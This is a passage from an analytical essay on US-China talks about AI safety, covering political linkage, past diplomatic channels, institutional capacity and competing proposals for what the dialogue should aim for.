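Several Chinese accounts blame Washington. Xiao calls the obstacles "less technical than political" and asks governments to avoid new sanctions or technology restrictions just before a dialogue. She lists American limits on Chinese humanoid robots and power equipment among the signs that mistrust is spreading. Geopolitechs notes that the United States did not invite China to a meeting of AI safety institutes it organised in San Francisco a few months after the Geneva talks. Hindustan Times reports that Beijing hesitates to commit to formal talks until Washington clarifies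 its goals, and that American officials are divided over how to regulate AI.

These complaints have some force. American agencies accused Chinese companies of copying models twelve days before the New York talks, and the Commerce Department released its chip rule three days before the Shenzhen summit. Washington also let the AI dialogue lapse in 2025. But Xiao's rule about timing would let Beijing delay any restriction it disliked by scheduling another meeting. Her own government had also still not published an agenda, even though it complains about unclear goals.

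The November chip rule is the best recent test of linkage, and Beijing did not respond as the punishment theory would suggest. Xi met Trump at the airport. China's summary of their meeting did not mention chips, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*. Analysts had told The Straits Times that the spying scandal at Nvidia would not block the talks. The evidence from the working-level AI talks is less certain, because the round reported for late November remains unconfirmed.

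### Four earlier channels

The two countries have opened and closed other channels, some of which had much better counterparts than the AI talks.

| Channel | Who dealt with whom | What stopped or weakened it | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber Working Group, from 2013 | Officials responsible for cyber policy | The US indictment of five Chinese officers, May 2014 | A new cyber agreement after 16 months |
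| Cyber agreement, 2015 | Senior officials and investigators | Disputes over whether China was complying | A broader dialogue in 2017 |
| Military talks | Serving officers and defence officials | Pelosi's visit to Taiwan, August 2022 | Restored after 15 months |
| Arms-control talks, from 2023 | Arms-control departments | US arms sales to Taiwan, July 2024 | The Lima sentence four months later, through the presidents |
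| Geneva AI dialogue, 2024 | Diplomats and technology officials | No declared suspension | A new dialogue in 2026 |

In May 2014 the US Justice Department charged five members of Unit 61398, a Chinese army unit that hacked foreign companies for trade information. It was the first time the department had indicted hackers who worked for a state, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Indictment of PLA officers* (2014). China suspended the two countries' cyber working group the same day, and would presumably have done so even if the group had been better trained. Xinhua's *China suspends cyber working group activities with US* (2014) reports that China's spokesman blamed an American "lack of sincerity". *China Reacts Strongly to US Announcement of Indictment Against Chinese Personnel* (2014), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, includes his claim that the Americans had fabricated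 the facts.

Xi and Barack Obama reached their cyber agreement in September 2015. Rennack and Theohary's *U.S.-China Cyber Agreement* lists its main commitments: the governments would promptly answer each other's requests for help with malicious cyber activity, refrain from stealing commercial secrets, work on international norms and create a high-level dialogue. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Chinese President Xi's September 2015 State Visit*, officials in the dialogue would meet twice a year to review how quickly and how well each side had answered requests, which they could check by going through a list.

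The promise on theft was much harder to check. It covered only thefts that a government conducted or knowingly supported, and only those "with the intent of providing competitive advantages to companies or commercial sectors". Suppose a hacker in China copies the designs for an American jet engine, and investigators trace the intrusion to a particular building. Beijing can reply that the hacker was a criminal it did not support, or that the air force wanted the designs, which would make the theft ordinary spying that the promise did not cover. To prove a violation, the Americans would need to know who gave the order and why, and the evidence for that is in Chinese files. More skilled investigators would find the building faster but would still lack that evidence.

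The cyber talks give McGuire's theory some support. The indictments came before the agreement, and Spetalnick and Martina (2015), in *Obama announces 'understanding' with China's Xi on cyber theft but remains wary*, report that Obama was still threatening sanctions on Chinese hackers when he announced it. Pressure may well have helped get Beijing to agree, but if Kimmel is right that the agreement was short-lived, it did not produce lasting compliance. According to the Los Angeles Times, Washington now believes the agreement put American companies at a disadvantage.

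The military talks had the best-matched counterparts. Officers on both sides understood ships, aircraft and collisions, and had standing formats for discussing them. China cut the talks anyway after Pelosi's visit, along with law-enforcement and climate talks unrelated to Taiwan. The arms-control talks also paired specialist departments, and the two sides held one round, in November 2023, before China suspended them.

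Having capable counterparts did not protect talks when Beijing wanted to make a political point, though it may help restart them afterwards. When Beran's team wanted the military talks back, it could ask about the level and topics of meetings that both sides already knew how to hold, whereas officials had to design the AI dialogue again in 2026. But the arms-control talks had professional staff too, and in November 2026 Trump, Xi and Putin were still only promising a dialogue on nuclear risks, with no date.

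Limited capacity explains the stall after the Geneva talks better than linkage to other disputes does. The officials at Geneva set no task to continue afterward. Neither government announced a suspension or named a provocation, and in August 2024, a month after China stopped the arms-control talks, Wang and Sullivan agreed to hold another round of AI talks.

### How mistrust and weak institutions feed each other

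These explanations can overlap, because one cause can make another worse. Suppose an exchange of testing methods needs approval from ten agencies, and each agency independently approves 90 per cent of such exchanges. Only about 35 per cent would go ahead. If relations deteriorated a little and each agency's approval rate fell to 80 per cent, only about 11 per cent would go ahead. If a single office made the decision, the share would fall only from 90 to 80 per cent. Real agencies talk to each other and a president can overrule them, so the numbers are only an illustration. But a modest rise in suspicion can block many more exchanges when many agencies can refuse and none can approve alone.

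Mistrust also keeps governments from building the institutions they lack. Xiao writes that American and Chinese researchers have fewer and fewer chances to work together directly, and wants them to be able to join technical talks without fearing trouble over future travel. American officials allege that China sends spies to Track 2 meetings, so they are unlikely to encourage their own testers to attend. If the two countries' testers never meet, they cannot become the counterparts that an official channel needs.

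Some of the mistrust is domestic. Lucero describes how Chinese experts and company heads lost much of their freedom to speak on policy after the government's crackdown on technology companies in 2021 and 2022. A leadership that is nervous about what its own experts might say abroad will send diplomats instead. In the United States, the White House removed Collin Burns from CAISI over his past at Anthropic. In both cases the government made a political decision not to rely on the people it had who understood the models, though from outside this looks like a lack of capacity.

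Asia Society anticipates much of this when it describes bureaucratic capacity as the constraint through which mistrust takes effect. That is plausible, but it makes the theory hard to refute, because almost any failure could count as mistrust working through a bureaucracy. A better test is a case where the politics changed while the institutions stayed the same.

In 2022 China cut off law-enforcement talks with the United States, including those on fentanyl. At Woodside in 2023 the two presidents ordered their governments to work together on drugs again, and Lucero reports that police cooperation and intelligence-sharing then began to produce results. The police agencies had existed throughout, so their skills were not the obstacle in 2022. The presidents also endorsed AI talks at Woodside, but there were no equivalent agencies to take them over, and much less followed. This single comparison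 is not conclusive, since China may have cared less about protecting its chemical companies than its AI companies. But it suggests that leaders can start cooperation quickly only where somebody is already able to carry it out.

Jiang Tianjiao of Fudan University told Hindustan Times that progress on joint steps "might also need some accident or crisis". Wang Yiwei of Renmin University thinks China may be ready to create a party "leading group" on AI, a type of body that centralises decisions across agencies. Beijing could set one up without waiting for a crisis, and it would give American officials a clearer idea of whom to approach.

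### The case against dialogue

Critics of the talks fear that they will leak secrets, including testing methods that could help China copy American models. Former American officials reply that the talks give Washington valuable insight into China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities, according to *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026). That reply answers the critics only if Washington learns more than it reveals. Washington probably has more to lose by discussing models, since China's best ones are mostly open for anyone to examine. It would learn more from discussing policy, because outsiders find it much harder to see how Beijing makes decisions about AI.

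Another objection is that talks use up time. Kimmel reports that American hawks think long negotiations preserve the status quo, which is sometimes what China wants. The Los Angeles Times describes a related pattern in which Beijing wins easier terms by saying it is behind, as many in Washington believe it did when it joined the World Trade Organization. But delay matters only if the talks are holding something up. The United States has no binding international AI rules waiting to be adopted, and Trump opposes such rules. The November chip rule was the obvious candidate for postponement, but Washington went ahead with it.

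The most common objection in Washington is that the United States would slow down alone. Kat Cammack, a Republican member of Congress, wrote that Beijing would be "perfectly happy to watch Washington scare America into slowing itself down". Chinese officials say that calls for a slowdown are an American attempt to stay ahead. These fears are compatible because they concern different kinds of slowdown. China would catch up if the United States slowed down alone, but the United States would keep its lead if both slowed down equally, so each side dislikes the version that the other might accept.

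This is a strong argument against a badly designed pause, but it has little force against the present dialogue because neither government has offered to slow anything. McGuire is deeply suspicious of Beijing but supports a dialogue as long as it stays on safety. According to VOA, he told a panel that it could help both governments understand the risks, but warned that the modest results of the September summit might be close to the most the relationship would allow.

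### What the talks should aim for

McGuire ultimately wants an agreement that limits what American and Chinese models can do. To get there, he would close the loopholes in chip controls and widen the American lead from eight months to 18 or 24, until China had more to fear from American models than from an agreement. He thinks the controls can achieve this because he estimates that China would produce only about 2 per cent as much AI computing power as American companies in 2026. He rejects both letting China catch up and hoping for good faith, and waiting for a disaster.

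Under this plan, it is clear enough why a China two years behind might want limits on American models, but much less clear why Washington would grant them just after winning a lead it regards as decisive. China might also respond to maximum pressure by stealing more or by taking more risks to catch up.

Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, also wants real constraints, namely shared warning signs and enforceable brakes, and does not think they require trust. But each side must still be confident that the other is holding back too, and neither government can check that yet.

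Triolo would aim lower, for a crisis mechanism with agreed red lines on matters such as AI-enabled cyberattacks, biological risks and model theft. MacCarthy and Schonander think even this is too much for now. They want government specialists to meet regularly and compare how they test for a short list of dangers, without any bargaining. They would firmly rule out using the talks either to limit Chinese AI or to loosen chip controls.

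*A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (Sheehan, 2026) contains the most developed version of this idea, "AI safety in parallel". Each country would make its own models safer because it considers this in its own interest, whatever the other does. The two would share selected lessons through official talks and, on less sensitive subjects, through Track 2. Binding agreements would be a bonus. Sheehan argues that the Americans should leave if Chinese officials came only to trade safety promises for chips, because a government that adopts safety measures as a favour to a rival is unlikely to do them well.

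To address leakage, Sheehan weighs how much a technique improves safety against how much it improves performance. If a method made a model 25 per cent safer and 2 per cent more capable, he thinks the United States would probably want even its adversaries to have it. Nobody can measure safety that precisely, so officials would be arguing over estimates. If an exchange looked too risky, the two sides could discuss their general approach to testing and leave out the details.

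He also distinguishes trust from confidence. An American who hears a Chinese official claim to take biological risks seriously has no reason to believe it. But if the official can explain which tests Chinese developers run, what went wrong with the early versions and how the testers fixed them, the American learns that somebody in China has done the testing. Such details, like the memos on AI failures that the Brookings and Tsinghua teams exchanged, give a government less reason to skip its own precautions. The information could also be discouraging. The Americans would learn something from a vague answer too, and it might strengthen the people in Washington who want to go faster.

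Parallel work requires less of both governments than McGuire's plan or Triolo's. Testers must be competent and have permission to speak, but no participant has to commit a company or ministry to anything, so the gap between expertise and authority matters less. Parallel work is also easier to resume after a suspension, since each country's own safety work would continue in the meantime.

Sheehan's approach cannot protect one country from a risk that the other has decided to accept. If a Chinese company released a model that could help terrorists make a pathogen, and Beijing judged the danger tolerable, American officials could share their test results and explain their concern, but Beijing would have made no promise they could cite. China would be in the same position if an American company released such a model and Washington accepted the risk. Sheehan accepts that his approach may prove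 insufficient, depending on how the technology develops, and that the two governments would then have to adapt quickly.
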